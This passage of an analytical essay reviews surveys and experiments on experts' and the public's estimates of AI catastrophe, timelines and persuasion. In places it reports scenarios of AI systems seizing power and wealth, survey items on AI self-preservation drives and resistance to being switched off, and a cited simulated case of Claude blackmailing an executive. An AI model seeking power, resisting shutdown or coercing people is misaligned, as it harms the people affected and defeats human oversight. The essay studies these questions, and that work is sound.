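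Readers argued about the choice of sceptics. One commenter thought the case for AI risk looked weaker because careful forecasters had spent weeks on it and barely changed their views. Another objected that the institute had selected these forecasters because they disagreed. The first replied that the superforecasters in the original tournament had barely changed their views either, and they weren't selected for scepticism. That reply is partly convincing, though the tournament gave people much less time on AI.

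The definition of catastrophe drew the most detailed criticism. A commenter who thought an AI takeover was quite likely said the definition covered only about a quarter of the existential catastrophe they expected from one. In the kind of takeover the commenter considered typical, AI systems end up with nearly all power and resources, but the economy grows massively and some people survive. The systems might gain legal rights and acquire most of the world's wealth through their own work, without killing anybody. The study's definition counts none of this as a catastrophe, because output and population stay high.

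The criticism also applies to the formula at the beginning, which treats catastrophe and great benefit as mutually exclusive. The commenter's takeover would count as a boom if measured by output alone. The Forecasting Research Institute replied that it had wanted a broader definition but couldn't write one that judges could apply, and that its worried advisers had thought the narrower one covered enough of the risk. It also conceded that the displacement question was "highly imperfect". The question counts a future in which people happily follow the advice of AI systems that serve them well, and may or may not count one in which people gradually merge with AI. The gap between 2045 and 2450 is too wide for these ambiguities to explain easily, but it doesn't show how many of those who expected AI to take control also expected to regret it.

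## Two surveys: AI researchers in 2023 and AI safety leaders in 2026

In October 2023 AI Impacts wrote to every researcher it could find who had published in 2022 at one of six leading venues for AI research, and 2,778 answered its survey. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, reports the results, and the journal version came out in October 2025. The forecasts are now out of date. The respondents thought AI was more than two decades away from solving a long-standing open problem in mathematics, and AI solved several in 2026. But the answers still show how hope and fear combined in a large group of people who, unlike Rosenberg and colleagues' 22 participants, were not chosen for their views.

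### Hope and fear in the same heads

Grace and colleagues asked about high-level machine intelligence, meaning unaided machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. The combined forecast was a 50% chance that it would be possible by 2047, thirteen years earlier than in a similar 2022 survey.

They then told respondents to assume that such machines would exist at some point, and to divide 100% among five long-run outcomes for humanity:

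| Outcome, assuming high-level machine intelligence | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|
| Extremely good, such as a fast rise in human flourishing | 10% | 23% |
| Good on balance | 25% | 29% |
| Roughly neutral | 20% | 21% |
| Bad on balance | 15% | 18% |
| Extremely bad, such as human extinction | 5% | 9% |

Most respondents (68%) thought good outcomes were more likely than bad ones. Of these net optimists, 48% gave extremely bad outcomes at least a 5% chance, and 59% of the net pessimists gave extremely good outcomes at least a 5% chance.

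About 33% of all respondents (48% of 68%) were therefore optimists who gave extremely bad outcomes at least a 5% chance. Since 58% of all respondents gave such outcomes at least that chance, more than half of the people who saw a real chance of disaster were optimists on balance.

Since everyone had to suppose that powerful AI had arrived, the more hopeful respondents should have been less fearful, and they were. Nearly four-fifths of the 32% who weren't net optimists gave extremely bad outcomes at least a 5% chance, compared with 48% of the net optimists. Part of that difference comes from the survey format, because the five answers had to add up to 100% and extremely bad outcomes counted towards classifying someone as a pessimist.

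Respondents' median estimate was an 80% chance that, within 30 years of high-level machine intelligence, technology would improve dramatically faster, for example ten times as fast. Their median estimate for an extremely good outcome was only 10%. They were also more doubtful that AI systems would act to gain power, a central part of the danger premise that Carlsmith's argument depends on. Of eleven traits that some leading AI systems might have by 2043, seeking power was the only one whose median rating fell below an even chance.

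### How the wording moved the answers

Each researcher also answered one of three questions about extinction, none of which told them to assume high-level machine intelligence. Chance decided who got which. AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) gives the results:

| Probability of human extinction, or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|
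| From future AI advances | 5% | 16.2% |
| From human inability to control future advanced AI systems | 10% | 19.4% |
| From future AI advances, within the next 100 years | 5% | 14.4% |

Losing control of AI is only one of the ways AI advances could cause a catastrophe, so researchers should have given a lower answer to the second question than to the first. They gave a higher one, probably because naming a cause makes a disaster easier to imagine. In their answers to the third question, they placed most of the risk within a century.

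In Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, the computer scientist Thomas Dietterich objected to the survey's emphasis. Some questions required respondents to assume that high-level machine intelligence would be built, which not every AI researcher accepts, and Dietterich thought almost any answer to them could support alarming conclusions. He is right that such answers are conditional risks and that quoting them as overall risks is a mistake. But the assumption doesn't seem to have inflated the numbers here. The mean answer was 9% on the question that assumed such machines would be built, and 14% to 19% on the three extinction questions, which didn't.

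The formula at the beginning implies that supposing powerful AI arrives should raise the risk, not lower it. The question format is again the most likely explanation. Dividing 100% among five outcomes leaves less for each one, and the extinction questions also included permanent disempowerment, which some researchers may have rated as bad on balance instead of extremely bad. So the wording affected the answers more than any doubts about AI's power did.

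### Which researchers were both hopeful and afraid

Respondents who had taken their undergraduate degree in Asia expected high-level machine intelligence about 11 years earlier than other respondents. Their median estimate of the probability of extinction or disempowerment was also higher, at 10%, compared with 5% for Europe and North America. But when respondents were asked to assume that high-level machine intelligence would exist, the median probability they gave to extremely bad outcomes was 5% in every region.

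We would expect this if the groups disagreed about AI's arrival but agreed about its danger. The evidence is weak, though. People like to answer in round numbers, so a small shift in opinion can move a median from 5% to 10%. Disagreement about arrival also can't explain why the Asian-educated group was more hopeful on the question that assumed arrival, with a median of 15% for extremely good outcomes against 10% elsewhere.

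Women generally expected less extreme outcomes in both directions. This could be because they doubted that AI would change the world much, or because they were wary of giving extreme answers.

Researchers who had thought a lot about the social effects of smarter-than-human machines gave extinction a median of 9%, and those who had thought little gave 5%. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* likewise found the least concern among the experts least familiar with AI safety. Whether the researchers who had thought more were also less hopeful is unclear, because Grace and colleagues print two tables that are hard to reconcile:

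| Researchers' views of high-level machine intelligence | Had thought a lot | Had thought little |
|---|---|---|
| First table: share giving extremely good outcomes more than 10% | 41% | 68% |
| First table: share giving extremely bad outcomes more than 10% | 71% | 34% |
| Second table: median for extremely good outcomes | 15% | 10% |
| Second table: median for extremely bad outcomes | 5% | 5% |

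The two tables contradict each other, because a group's median can't be 5% if 71% of the group gave more than 10%. In the first table, the people who had thought most about the subject look much gloomier, while in the second they look slightly more hopeful and no more afraid. The second fits better with the survey as a whole, in which only 38% of respondents gave extremely bad outcomes a probability of 10% or more. If the first table were right, the people it counts would make up almost all of that 38%, leaving practically none among the roughly 970 respondents who had given the subject a moderate amount of thought.

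### The correlation nobody seems to have published

All these comparisons are between groups. A more direct test is whether the individual researchers who expected powerful AI soonest also gave the highest estimates of extinction. Grace and colleagues put the anonymised answers online but don't report this correlation. AI Impacts (2024) published a reanalysis by Tom Adamczewski, *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, which is about the forecasts of dates. According to *Reanalyzing the 2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI*, a post announcing it, Adamczewski's code is open for anyone to use on the data. Nobody appears to have published the correlation between dates and extinction estimates. The closest evidence is Heninger's spot check of random pairs of answers from machine-learning researchers, which showed no visible pattern.

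The data could support a much better test than a spot check. Grace and colleagues used forecasts of high-level machine intelligence from 1,714 people, and about 95% of respondents answered one of the extinction questions, so around 1,600 people should have given both a forecast and an extinction answer. A correlation calculated from that many people would have a margin of error of only about 0.05 in either direction.

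Anyone comparing respondents' forecasts will have to account for how the questions were worded. Grace and colleagues gave some respondents fixed years and asked for probabilities, and gave others fixed probabilities and asked for years. The first group put an even chance of high-level machine intelligence 34 years away, and the second put it 17 years away. Respondents asked when machines could do every task gave an even chance by 2047, while those asked about every occupation gave an even chance by 2116, though the two events should be nearly the same. Pooling people who answered different versions would hide most of what their dates reveal about them.

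AI Impacts ran the survey again in 2024, and Katja Grace, who leads it, wrote in its *FAQ* on 31 October 2025 that the results were "coming soon". In mid-April 2026 that was still the newest post on the AI Impacts blog.

### Did worried researchers answer more often?

Only 15% of the researchers whom AI Impacts contacted took part. If researchers who worried about AI were more likely to respond, the 5% median would be too high. AI Impacts tried to prevent this by paying each participant $50 and by describing the topic in the invitation as "the future of AI progress", without mentioning risk. About 95% of those who started the survey finished it, so few people quit at the questions about extinction.

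The best evidence that the result wasn't caused by worried researchers being more likely to take the survey comes from respondents with little interest in the subject. Only 10.3% of respondents said that the social impact of smarter-than-human machines had been a particular interest of theirs. Grace found that among those who had at most discussed it a few times, the median estimate for extinction or disempowerment was also 5%. These respondents are unlikely to have spent a quarter of an hour on a survey because of a danger they had barely thought about.

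Some groups did answer less often. Researchers in industry were 61% as common among respondents as among non-respondents, and people with an Asian undergraduate degree answered at 84% of the overall rate. Grace points out that, since the Asian-educated respondents expected AI sooner and thought it riskier, a representative survey would probably have found shorter timelines and more fear. That is true, but it corrects only for differences that Grace could look up, and the opinions of the 85% who didn't answer are unknown.

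### Fifty-nine AI safety leaders

The second survey covered attendees of the 2026 Summit on Existential Security, a small event for leaders in the field of existential risk, so its sample was far from representative. The organisers surveyed attendees in February, before the summit, and 59 agreed to have their answers published. An AI model, Claude Opus 4.6, wrote most of the published summary, and the organisers report that they checked its claims and found no errors.

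| | AI researchers, October 2023 | Summit attendees, February 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Respondents | 2,778 | 59 |
| Median chance of extinction or permanent disempowerment | 5%, from AI, within 100 years | 25%, from any cause, before 2100 |
| Date by which powerful AI has an even chance | 2047 | 2033 |
| What counts as powerful AI | Machines can do every task better and more cheaply than people | Machines can do more than 90% of the jobs in the 2025 economy better and more cheaply |

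The attendees were more worried than the researchers and expected powerful AI sooner. Experts differed from superforecasters in the same way in the 2022 tournament. Some of the difference in dates comes from the attendees' survey using a definition that is easier to meet, and from more than two years of AI progress between the surveys.

Timelines can explain very little of the difference in fear. Even when the researchers assumed that high-level machine intelligence would exist, their median probability of an extremely bad outcome was only 5%. The attendees would have given 25% without that assumption. Apart from differences in question wording and the other causes of catastrophe that the attendees could count, the gap has to come from beliefs about how dangerous AI is.

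The attendees also disagreed widely among themselves. Their estimates ran from 5% to 95%, with a mean of 34%, and nine of the 59 gave 70% or more. Their AGI dates were much closer together, ranging from 2027 to 2045, with half between 2031 and 2036.

### What a correlation of −0.25 amounts to

The organisers calculated the correlation between AGI date and risk estimate, a figure that is missing for the researchers. Across the 59 attendees it was −0.25, on a scale from −1 to +1, so people who expected AGI sooner tended to give higher risks.

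Squaring the correlation of 0.25 gives about 0.06, so the attendees' AGI dates account for about 6% of the variation in their risk estimates. Those estimates had a standard deviation of 24 percentage points, which is roughly their typical distance from the mean. Someone who guessed an attendee's risk estimate from their AGI date would still typically be wrong by about 23 points.

A weak correlation can still come with a noticeable average difference. If the dates had a standard deviation of about four years, which fits their spread, the best-fit line would be about 8 points lower for an attendee who said 2036 than for one who said 2031.

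Even that is uncertain, because a sample of 59 is small. The 95% confidence interval for the correlation runs from about −0.48 to +0.01, so the answers are compatible with a fairly strong link between short timelines and fear among people like these, or with no link. If there were no link, samples of this size would produce a correlation at least this far from zero about 6% of the time.

### Why the date should hardly matter by 2100

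If the correlation is real, the question's deadline probably explains little of it. People who expect AGI sooner would give it a better chance of arriving before the deadline, but the deadline was 2100, and every attendee gave AGI at least an even chance of arriving by 2045.

Suppose two attendees both put the chance that AGI would end in extinction or disempowerment at 34%, the average answer. One gives AGI an even chance of arriving by 2031, the other by 2036. If each thinks the yearly chance of AGI arriving stays constant until it does, the second is still more than 99% sure that it will arrive before 2100. Their risk estimates should then differ by about 0.2 points, not 8.

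A more generous assumption is that AGI stays dangerous every year after it arrives, so an earlier arrival leaves more years for things to go wrong. Under this assumption, the gap grows to about 2 points, and the gap between the extreme dates, 2027 and 2045, is 7 or 8 points. The line through the actual answers gives a gap of about 27 points between those dates.

Even if a catastrophe requires superintelligence, which might take decades to follow AGI, the delay wouldn't make much difference either. *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (2022) cites an expert survey in which the median respondent gave a 75% chance that superintelligence would follow within 30 years. If AGI arrived in 2045, those 30 years would end in 2075, still well before the deadline.

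Real forecasts are also more spread out than the ones in this arithmetic. In January 2026 Daniel Kokotajlo, of the AI Futures Project, gave a 10% chance that superintelligence would arrive by 2027 and a 10% chance that it would arrive only after 2195. Attendees with later dates may have given more probability to "not this century", which would add a few points to the gap. The interval around the correlation reaches zero, so the answers are also compatible with a gap of only 2 points. But if the link is about as strong as it looks, the deadline alone can't explain it.

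Another possible explanation is that an early AGI leaves less time to prepare. Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* describes a later arrival in which AI at about today's level has had a decade to spread through the economy, and governments, companies and individuals have had time to get used to it. An attendee who expects AGI in 2029 can't count on that time to adapt.

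The attendees' priorities fit this explanation. Those who expected AGI by 2032 leaned towards spending more of the field's resources on preventing a takeover by AI with goals of its own, while those who expected it later leaned clearly towards spending less. People who think researchers have time to solve alignment would be both less worried and more willing to spend resources elsewhere.

However, it isn't obvious how much extra time would help. In *Forecasting thread* (September 2022), Eli Lifland wrote that he knew of no survey that had asked how AI risk varies with AI's arrival date, and he invited people to post their own forecasts. He put the overall risk at about 50%. He thought more years would allow more technical work and a bigger safety field, but might also leave researchers less time to study strong systems, or put people who cared nothing about alignment in the lead. He concluded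 that timelines mattered a fair bit but not overwhelmingly.

The researchers' surveys are some evidence against a large effect. Between 2022 and 2023, their expected date for high-level machine intelligence moved thirteen years earlier. If lost preparation time weighed heavily on them, their mean probability of an extremely bad outcome if such machines are built should have risen, but it fell from 14% to 9%. Grace and colleagues invited researchers from four more venues in 2023, but respondents from the original two gave similar answers to everyone else. Other things also changed between the surveys, including a sudden rise in government interest in AI safety, so the comparison can't rule the effect out.

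The remaining explanation is a shared outlook, the social link described at the beginning. The correlation alone can't separate this from the effect of lost time, because either would lead people who expect AGI sooner to give higher risk estimates. Asking attendees to estimate the risk separately for AGI arriving in 2028, 2035 and 2045 would help tell the two apart. If each person's estimates fell steeply with later dates, lost time would explain the correlation. If they hardly changed, the cause would have to be something that differs between people.

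The answers to the risk question are also hard to interpret because it covered extinction or permanent disempowerment from any cause. One respondent thought extinction fairly hard to bring about and placed most of their probability on the indirect effects of technology, such as a nuclear war after civilisation collapses. Estimates like that depend less on when AGI arrives. Attendees also disagreed about what disempowerment meant. One put extinction below 10% but thought disempowerment considerably more likely, and added that it might not make the future bad. Another did not count a future as disempowerment if human preferences, after careful reflection, still had a major influence on it, even if there were no longer any humans like today's. So two people who gave the same high answer may have had very different futures in mind, one disastrous and the other acceptable to them.

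### Who was at the summit

The organisers warned that their sample leaned towards people who already thought these risks deserve attention, and that publishing only the answers of those who consented added another bias. Readers thought the problem was more fundamental.

One critic described the process as an echo chamber, in which the organisers invite people partly because they share a set of ideas, ask them to read memos by central figures who hold those ideas, poll them, and then report that the field's leaders agree. He guessed that the invitees represented perhaps 30% of the thinking on existential risk and AI safety. His main example was the survey's clearest consensus, that the field should work more on the danger of people using AI to seize power. Several widely read memos had argued for this.

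An organiser accepted that the group was heavily selected but doubted that the memos had swayed it much. The organisers had highlighted some memos at first, then ranked them by attendees' votes, and the ones arguing for more attention to human takeovers did well. Many attendees had probably filled in the survey before reading any memos, and many had thought about the questions long before. This is a fair reply about the memos, but it doesn't answer the larger complaint about selection, since people invited for sharing an outlook would vote for memos that express it.

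Another critic listed five groups with different views of existential risk, including MIRI, campaigners for a pause in AI development, academic machine-learning researchers and people close to Anthropic, and suggested judging the guest list by whether it included each group's fiercest critics of the consensus. An attendee estimated that two or three of the five were decently represented. The critic worried more that a gathering this large mixes a few real leaders with many other people, so its survey averages describe neither group.

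A third reader pointed out that the survey's early AGI dates and high risk estimates both partly reflect who attended the summit. People who think AGI is far away have less reason to make AI safety their career, and those who worry mainly about the harms of present-day AI tend to call themselves AI ethicists and wouldn't come to a summit on existential security.

Self-selection can produce far higher numbers than the summit's. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports how an audience at Harvard University answered a question adapted from the 2023 survey of researchers. The audience's median answer before the event fell in the band from 40% to 60%, compared with 5% for the researchers. The wording differed slightly and AI had advanced in the meantime, but people who attend an event on AI and existential risk mostly think already that the subject is worth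 discussing.

Selection also distorts the correlation, and can make later AGI dates go with more fear even when the two opinions are unrelated. Suppose that 50 of 100 people expect AGI soon and 50 expect it late, and that in each half, 25 think it very dangerous and 25 don't. The 25 who think AGI is both distant and harmless see no reason to attend a summit about it, and everyone else comes. At the summit, everyone who expects AGI late is very worried, but only half of those who expect it soon are. Among the attendees, the correlation between late dates and fear is +0.5.

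The real summit showed the opposite pattern, in which people who expected AGI sooner tended to be more afraid. If the summit selected its guests in a similar way, the link between short timelines and fear is probably stronger among people in general than the correlation of −0.25 suggests. The narrow range of dates is another reason to think so, because a correlation usually shrinks when everyone's answers are close together, and nobody at the summit expected AGI in 2060.

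## Two tests of whether arguments about danger change minds

An experiment could show whether persuading people that AI is dangerous also persuades them that it is powerful, by measuring both beliefs before and after giving them an argument about danger. A correlation among the summit's guests can't show this. Severin Field's survey of 111 AI experts, *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, included roughly this kind of experiment. AI Impacts ran a simpler test, a poll that showed 500 Americans arguments for existential risk.

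### What divided the experts

Field emailed 1,090 people, mostly authors of papers at the machine-learning conference NeurIPS, and about one in ten replied. They rated nine statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). AGI here meant AI that is better at research in science, technology, engineering and mathematics than the best human scientists. These are the average ratings of six statements before the experts had read anything:

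| Statement | Safety researchers | Academics | Industry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Existing machine-learning methods can produce AGI | 3.57 | 2.40 | 2.29 |
| AGI is too far away to be worth worrying about | 1.86 | 3.18 | 2.93 |
| Catastrophic risks from advanced AI are generally overstated | 1.57 | 3.27 | 3.57 |
| Future AIs will be tools without their own goals or drives | 2.57 | 3.09 | 3.50 |
| People can always turn off AIs that behave badly | 1.29 | 2.93 | 2.71 |
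| Drives for self-preservation and control will emerge in advanced AIs | 3.71 | 3.35 | 3.36 |

The safety researchers were much more worried than the other two groups and much more inclined to believe that existing methods can produce AGI, as the shared capability premise predicts. But the evidence is thin. All nine of the safety researchers' averages are multiples of one-seventh, so they almost certainly come from only seven people. Most of the safety researchers had also been through the same fellowship in Cambridge, so they may have picked up both opinions from the same readings and colleagues. And someone who doubts that existing methods can produce AGI may still expect it from new ones.

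Field also found two clusters of opinion across all the experts. In one, AI is a controllable tool. Experts who thought future AIs would have no goals of their own also tended to think that people can always turn them off and that catastrophic risks are overstated. In the other, AI is an uncontrollable agent. Experts who expected drives for self-preservation to emerge also tended to think that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, and they knew more AI safety theory.

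The statement about existing methods belongs to neither cluster. The two outlooks differ mainly over whether AI will have goals and whether people can control it, which are both part of the danger premise. An expert with the tool outlook could therefore still expect AI to become enormously capable.

Field reports that experts with the tool outlook, who saw AI as controllable, preferred "shorter AGI timelines", meaning they wanted AGI sooner. Most surveys use "timeline" for a forecast, but Field asked when people should build AGI, with answers ranging from never to as fast as possible. Experts who wanted it soon rated the statement about turning AIs off 3.4 on average, and those who never wanted it rated it 1.8. At the summit, people who expected AGI sooner tended to be more worried. The two findings are compatible, because someone can expect AGI within five years and wish that nobody would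 build it.

Wanting AGI soon is also the survey's closest measure of hope, because none of its nine statements mentions benefits. By that measure, the hopeful experts were less fearful, as hopeful researchers were in AI Impacts' survey.

### Four readings and no clear effect

After the first round of ratings, each expert received one of four short texts at random. One was an excerpt in which Stuart Russell, the author of a leading AI textbook, summarises the fear that machines will pursue the wrong objectives. Another came from Bill Joy's *Why the Future Doesn't Need Us*, an influential warning that is mostly about other technologies. The third was a vivid scenario of the near future from Leopold Aschenbrenner's *Situational Awareness*. The last was a WIRED article about blocking malicious uses of AI, which served as a baseline because it mentions neither AGI nor existential risk. The experts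 then rated the nine statements again.

Their answers moved slightly towards concern, but not by enough to rule out chance, and the four texts had similar effects. The experts liked Russell's excerpt best. The statement about existing methods could have picked up a change in belief about AI's power, but there was no clear change.

Only 87 people reached the second round of ratings, about 22 for each text. If a person's rating shifts randomly by about a point between rounds, the average changes in two groups of 22 must differ by about 0.6 points to be statistically significant. That is about a third of the gap between academics and safety researchers over whether catastrophic risks are overstated. So the experiment makes it unlikely that the texts converted large numbers of readers, but it would have missed a modest effect on either belief.

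Field suggests that some scepticism comes from not knowing the arguments. Only 15% of the experts who knew the term "scalable oversight" (methods for supervising AI systems that become more capable than people) thought people could always turn an AI off, compared with 41% of those who didn't know it. But experts who were given an argument to read barely changed their views. Perhaps five minutes of reading is too short, or perhaps people who already worry about AI are more likely to learn the vocabulary.

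Some of the expert readers rejected the warning about danger because they didn't accept its claims about AI's power. One complained that the text extrapolates "naively from a graph", and another compared it with old predictions that computers would match the brain once they had enough transistors.

### Ten arguments and one about music

Katja Grace and Nathan Young ran their poll mostly because they were curious whether the public would agree with them about which arguments were weak. In AI Impacts' *What happens if you present 500 people with an argument*, Grace calls it "small and scrappy" and says it was not carefully checked for errors. Each person first said how likely it was that very advanced AI, if humanity develops it, would cause humanity to go extinct or be substantially disempowered. They then read one argument, rated how compelling it was and answered the question again. Ten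 of the arguments were the ones described earlier alongside Carlsmith's. The eleventh was a control, which argued only that AI might contribute substantially to music production.

People started with fairly high estimates, with a mean of 24% and a median of 11%. After reading, 20% of them raised their estimate, 15% lowered it and 65% kept it the same. The ten real arguments raised the average by about 1.3 percentage points.

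That rise is barely distinguishable from noise. About 100 people moved up and 75 moved down, and if each direction were equally likely, a split at least this uneven would happen about 7% of the time. People also moved more in both directions when they answered with a slider, probably because it is hard to land on the same number twice. They gave much lower estimates when they chose from buttons, two of which offered ranges below 5%.

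The music argument ranked third from bottom at raising estimates, ahead of two real arguments, yet people rated it the third most compelling of the eleven. They may have meant that it was a good argument about music, but then we can't learn much about fear of AI from the ratings.

The arguments that raised estimates most were about familiar human processes getting out of hand, such as people using AI to build weapons or to impose a future that others would hate. Arguments about AI agents with bad goals did less well, and the argument from expert opinion did worst. This was probably because, as a reader of the post suggested, the argument mentioned experts who give extinction a chance of about 5%. That is lower than many people's first answer, so deferring to the experts meant lowering it. With only about 45 people per argument, the exact ranking means little.

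Counterarguments seem to have had a larger effect than the arguments. In a first, smaller round, AI Impacts listed objections under each argument, and 21 people lowered their estimates while only 7 raised them. When Grace and Young removed the objections, more people raised their estimates than lowered them. The rounds were separate polls, so other differences between them could have contributed to the change.

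The poll can't show whether fear of AI spreads belief in its power, because its question told everyone to suppose that very advanced AI exists. It would have recorded no change in the imaginary listener from the beginning who raised the chance of powerful AI from 30% to 40% after a warning but left the conditional risk at 20%. The listener who also raised the chance to 40% but cut the conditional risk to 5% would have looked simply reassured, although this person had come to think both powerful AI and benefits from it were more likely.

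### Frightening texts that left belief in AI's abilities alone

*Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (Hou, Hao and colleagues, June 2026) reports a more informative experiment. It mainly tested whether describing AI in human terms, as something that "thinks" or "decides", changes what people believe about it, and found little or no immediate effect. To check that a single reading session could change anyone's opinion, the researchers gave one group a set of alarming texts, which they called the Doomsday packet.

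The packet was seven or eight pages long and contained excerpts from a white paper on catastrophic risks, a New York Times article about the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton leaving Google to warn about AI, and an Anthropic report in which its model Claude blackmails an executive in a simulated company. The other four groups read neutral articles about chatbots or recommendation systems. All the readers were Americans without a background in computer science, and 97 of the 100 who read the Doomsday packet passed a comprehension test.

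The questions covered AI's abilities, its dangers and its overall effect on society:

| Average change after reading | Doomsday packet | The four other packets |
|---|---|---|
| AI has a positive impact on society (five-point scale) | −0.40 | +0.05 to +0.13 |
| Testing can make AI safe (five-point scale) | −0.32 | +0.13 to +0.27 |
| People may lose control of AI (five-point scale) | −0.14 | −0.75 to −0.29 |
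| AI will be at least as good as doctors in 10 to 20 years | −4 points | −6 to 0 points |
| AI will be at least as good as teachers in 10 to 20 years | +4 points | −1 to +4 points |
| AI will replace human experts and put them out of work | +9 points | −3 to +4 points |

The alarming texts made people gloomier about AI's effect on society and less confident in safety testing, with strong evidence for both changes. Hou and colleagues also combined six questions about AI replacing people into one score, which was 0.20 both before and after the reading. The evidence favours no change in that score by about seven to one, and any average shift was probably no more than about four percentage points either way.

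So people became more afraid of AI but not more impressed by it, at least by its ability to do human jobs. Of the imaginary listeners, they most resemble the one who accepts the danger, still thinks transformative AI is as likely to arrive as before, and therefore expects less benefit.

The combined score hides some movement because it mixes questions about what AI will be able to do with questions about what people want, such as whether they would prefer an AI doctor. The share preferring AI fell by 6 points for doctors and 4 for teachers, while the share expecting AI to put experts out of work rose by 9. That rise is the only hint that the fear also increased belief in AI's power somewhat. It is inconclusive by Hou and colleagues' own standard, and with thirteen outcomes in the study, one result of this size could easily occur by chance. The two questions about how good AI will be at doctors'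 and teachers' work moved in opposite directions, each with a margin of error of roughly 6 to 9 points.

The result on losing control is also hard to interpret. Hou and colleagues asked different questions before and after the reading, and the later ones were more extreme, such as whether people may one day be unable to turn AI off. Agreement fell in every group, but least among those who had read the Doomsday packet, who ended up 0.15 to 0.6 points more worried than the other groups. Hou and colleagues tested only the change within the Doomsday group, so they call this result inconclusive too, but the comparison between groups suggests that the packet raised fear of losing control.

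The packet contained strong claims about AI's power, including that it may soon rival nuclear weapons. Someone could believe this and still doubt that AI will teach children well, so the survey may have missed a change in belief about the kind of power the texts described. The 2023 study that paired worried and sceptical forecasters found a similar gap between AI's skill at cognitive work and its control over events.

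The neutral packets didn't make people much more impressed by AI either. One of the chatbot texts was an OpenAI press release comparing a model's performance with that of PhD students. The share of its readers who expected AI to match doctors either stayed the same or fell by 5 points, depending on the wording of the packet. People seem slow to change their opinion of AI's future abilities after reading a single text.

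### Headlines about extinction

Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, used a much larger sample of 10,800 people across three experiments in the United States and Britain in 2024. Participants saw five headlines about AI's existential risks, its immediate harms or its benefits, while a control group saw none. Hoes and Gilardi were testing a common complaint that talk of extinction makes people forget about present-day problems such as bias and misinformation, and they found no consistent evidence that it does.

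The existential headlines raised people's ratings of AI's capability to cause existential harm, by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in one experiment and 0.25 in another. This is not clear evidence that warnings increase belief in AI's power, because participants were asked how likely it was that AI "will cause or be capable of causing" each harm. Someone could give a higher rating after becoming convinced of AI's power, or after always expecting AI to be powerful and now thinking it more dangerous.

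Hoes and Gilardi noticed part of this problem after the first experiment, and then asked separately how likely each outcome was within ten years and how large its impact would be. But the likelihood of an existential harm within ten years still combines the chance that AI becomes powerful with the chance that it then does damage.

All three of Hoes and Gilardi's experiments measured the benefits people expected from AI, and the second also measured AI's perceived power and people's feelings towards it. The article charts each group's ratings of the benefits, which were well above those of existential risks for both capability and likelihood, but it analyses only how the frightening headlines affected ratings of the risks. The data are online, so anyone could check whether reading about extinction made people expect more from AI, less, or the same. The third experiment had about 1,200 people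 per group, so even a small effect should be detectable.

### Changing the date instead of the danger

The political scientists Anil Menon and Baobao Zhang tested the link in the other direction, by telling people when powerful AI would arrive and then measuring their worry. In March 2024 they told some of their 2,440 American participants that "transformative AI" would cause job losses by 2026, and others by 2030 or 2060. A control group received no date. UC Merced's *Future Shock or Future Shrug?* (2025), which prints the abstract of their *Journal of Politics* article, reports that people who read any forecast worried more about job losses than the control group, but earlier dates generally didn't worry them more than later ones. The university's news story, *People Don't Worry About Losing Jobs to AI* (2025), mentions slightly more worry with shorter timelines, so any effect of the date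 was small.

The experiment can't show whether expecting powerful AI sooner would make people more afraid. Participants read that powerful AI might come in 2026, but most apparently didn't believe it. ScienceBlog reports that most didn't change their minds about when automation would affect them.

The forecasts also did not change support for policies such as job retraining and a universal basic income. Messages about extinction seem even less likely to make people act. In a test with 1,063 people, *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025) found that risks to jobs and children had the most potential to mobilise people, and existential risk had the least in every demographic group. People may find extinction too remote to act on even if they accept the argument that it could happen.

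### An hour with the author of the argument

The Harvard audience that gave the unusually high estimates in March 2026 heard a much longer case for danger. Soares spoke for about 13 minutes on *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. The Harvard physicist Greg Kestin then questioned him and raised counterarguments for about 35 minutes, and the audience asked questions at the end.

*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* found that the average estimate of extinction or permanent disempowerment rose from 50.5% to 56.9% among the 89 people who answered both before and after the event. Newcomers changed their estimates most. Of the 15 people who had previously heard only a little about the arguments, nine raised their estimates and none lowered them. Of the ten who called themselves experts, two lowered their estimates and none raised them. This may help explain why Field's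 experts hardly changed their views, although most of them weren't specialists in AI safety.

The event had no comparison group, and Kestin and Soares wrote the report themselves. Even in an anonymous survey, people who have just heard a speaker may give the answers they think the speaker wants. Another 40 people answered only the first survey, and if they were less convinced than those who answered both, the measured rise is too large. Still, this audience's views shifted about five times as much as those of people in the AI Impacts poll. An hour of conversation may be a better way to study how argument changes minds than a paragraph on a screen.

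The Harvard question also differed from the poll's. It asked people to assume that companies would develop AI largely unimpeded, but not that they would succeed in making it very advanced. A listener could raise their estimate after becoming convinced that superhuman AI is coming, that it would be deadly, or both. Kestin and Soares didn't ask how capable their audience expected AI to become, so it's unclear how much each belief contributed to the rise.

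A fairly simple experiment could divide it. Researchers would randomly assign people to read about AI's growing abilities, its dangers, or something else. They would then ask people to estimate the chance that powerful AI arrives by some date and, if it does, the chance of catastrophe and the chance of a great benefit. In the Jeffrey example at the beginning, the warning raised the chance of arrival from 30% to 40%. If people's estimates have a standard deviation of about 30 points, 140 people in each group would give an 80% chance of detecting a rise that large.

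The hard part would be writing the text about danger, because it would normally also have to claim that AI will become powerful. The researchers could tell readers to suppose that powerful AI already exists and argue only about what it would do. If those readers still raised their estimates of how soon powerful AI will arrive, fear itself would be making AI seem more powerful.

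## The warnings of September 2026 and the charge that they were a sales pitch

Six months after Soares spoke at Harvard, a few posts on X brought the same fear to a far larger audience. On 8 September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, announced that he was resigning from Anthropic. He had spent three years on pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from vast quantities of data, first at OpenAI and then at Anthropic, which he had considered more cautious. According to The Straits Times' *Anthropic boss calls for slowing pace of AI development* (2026), he now thought that neither company was acting responsibly and that both were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives".

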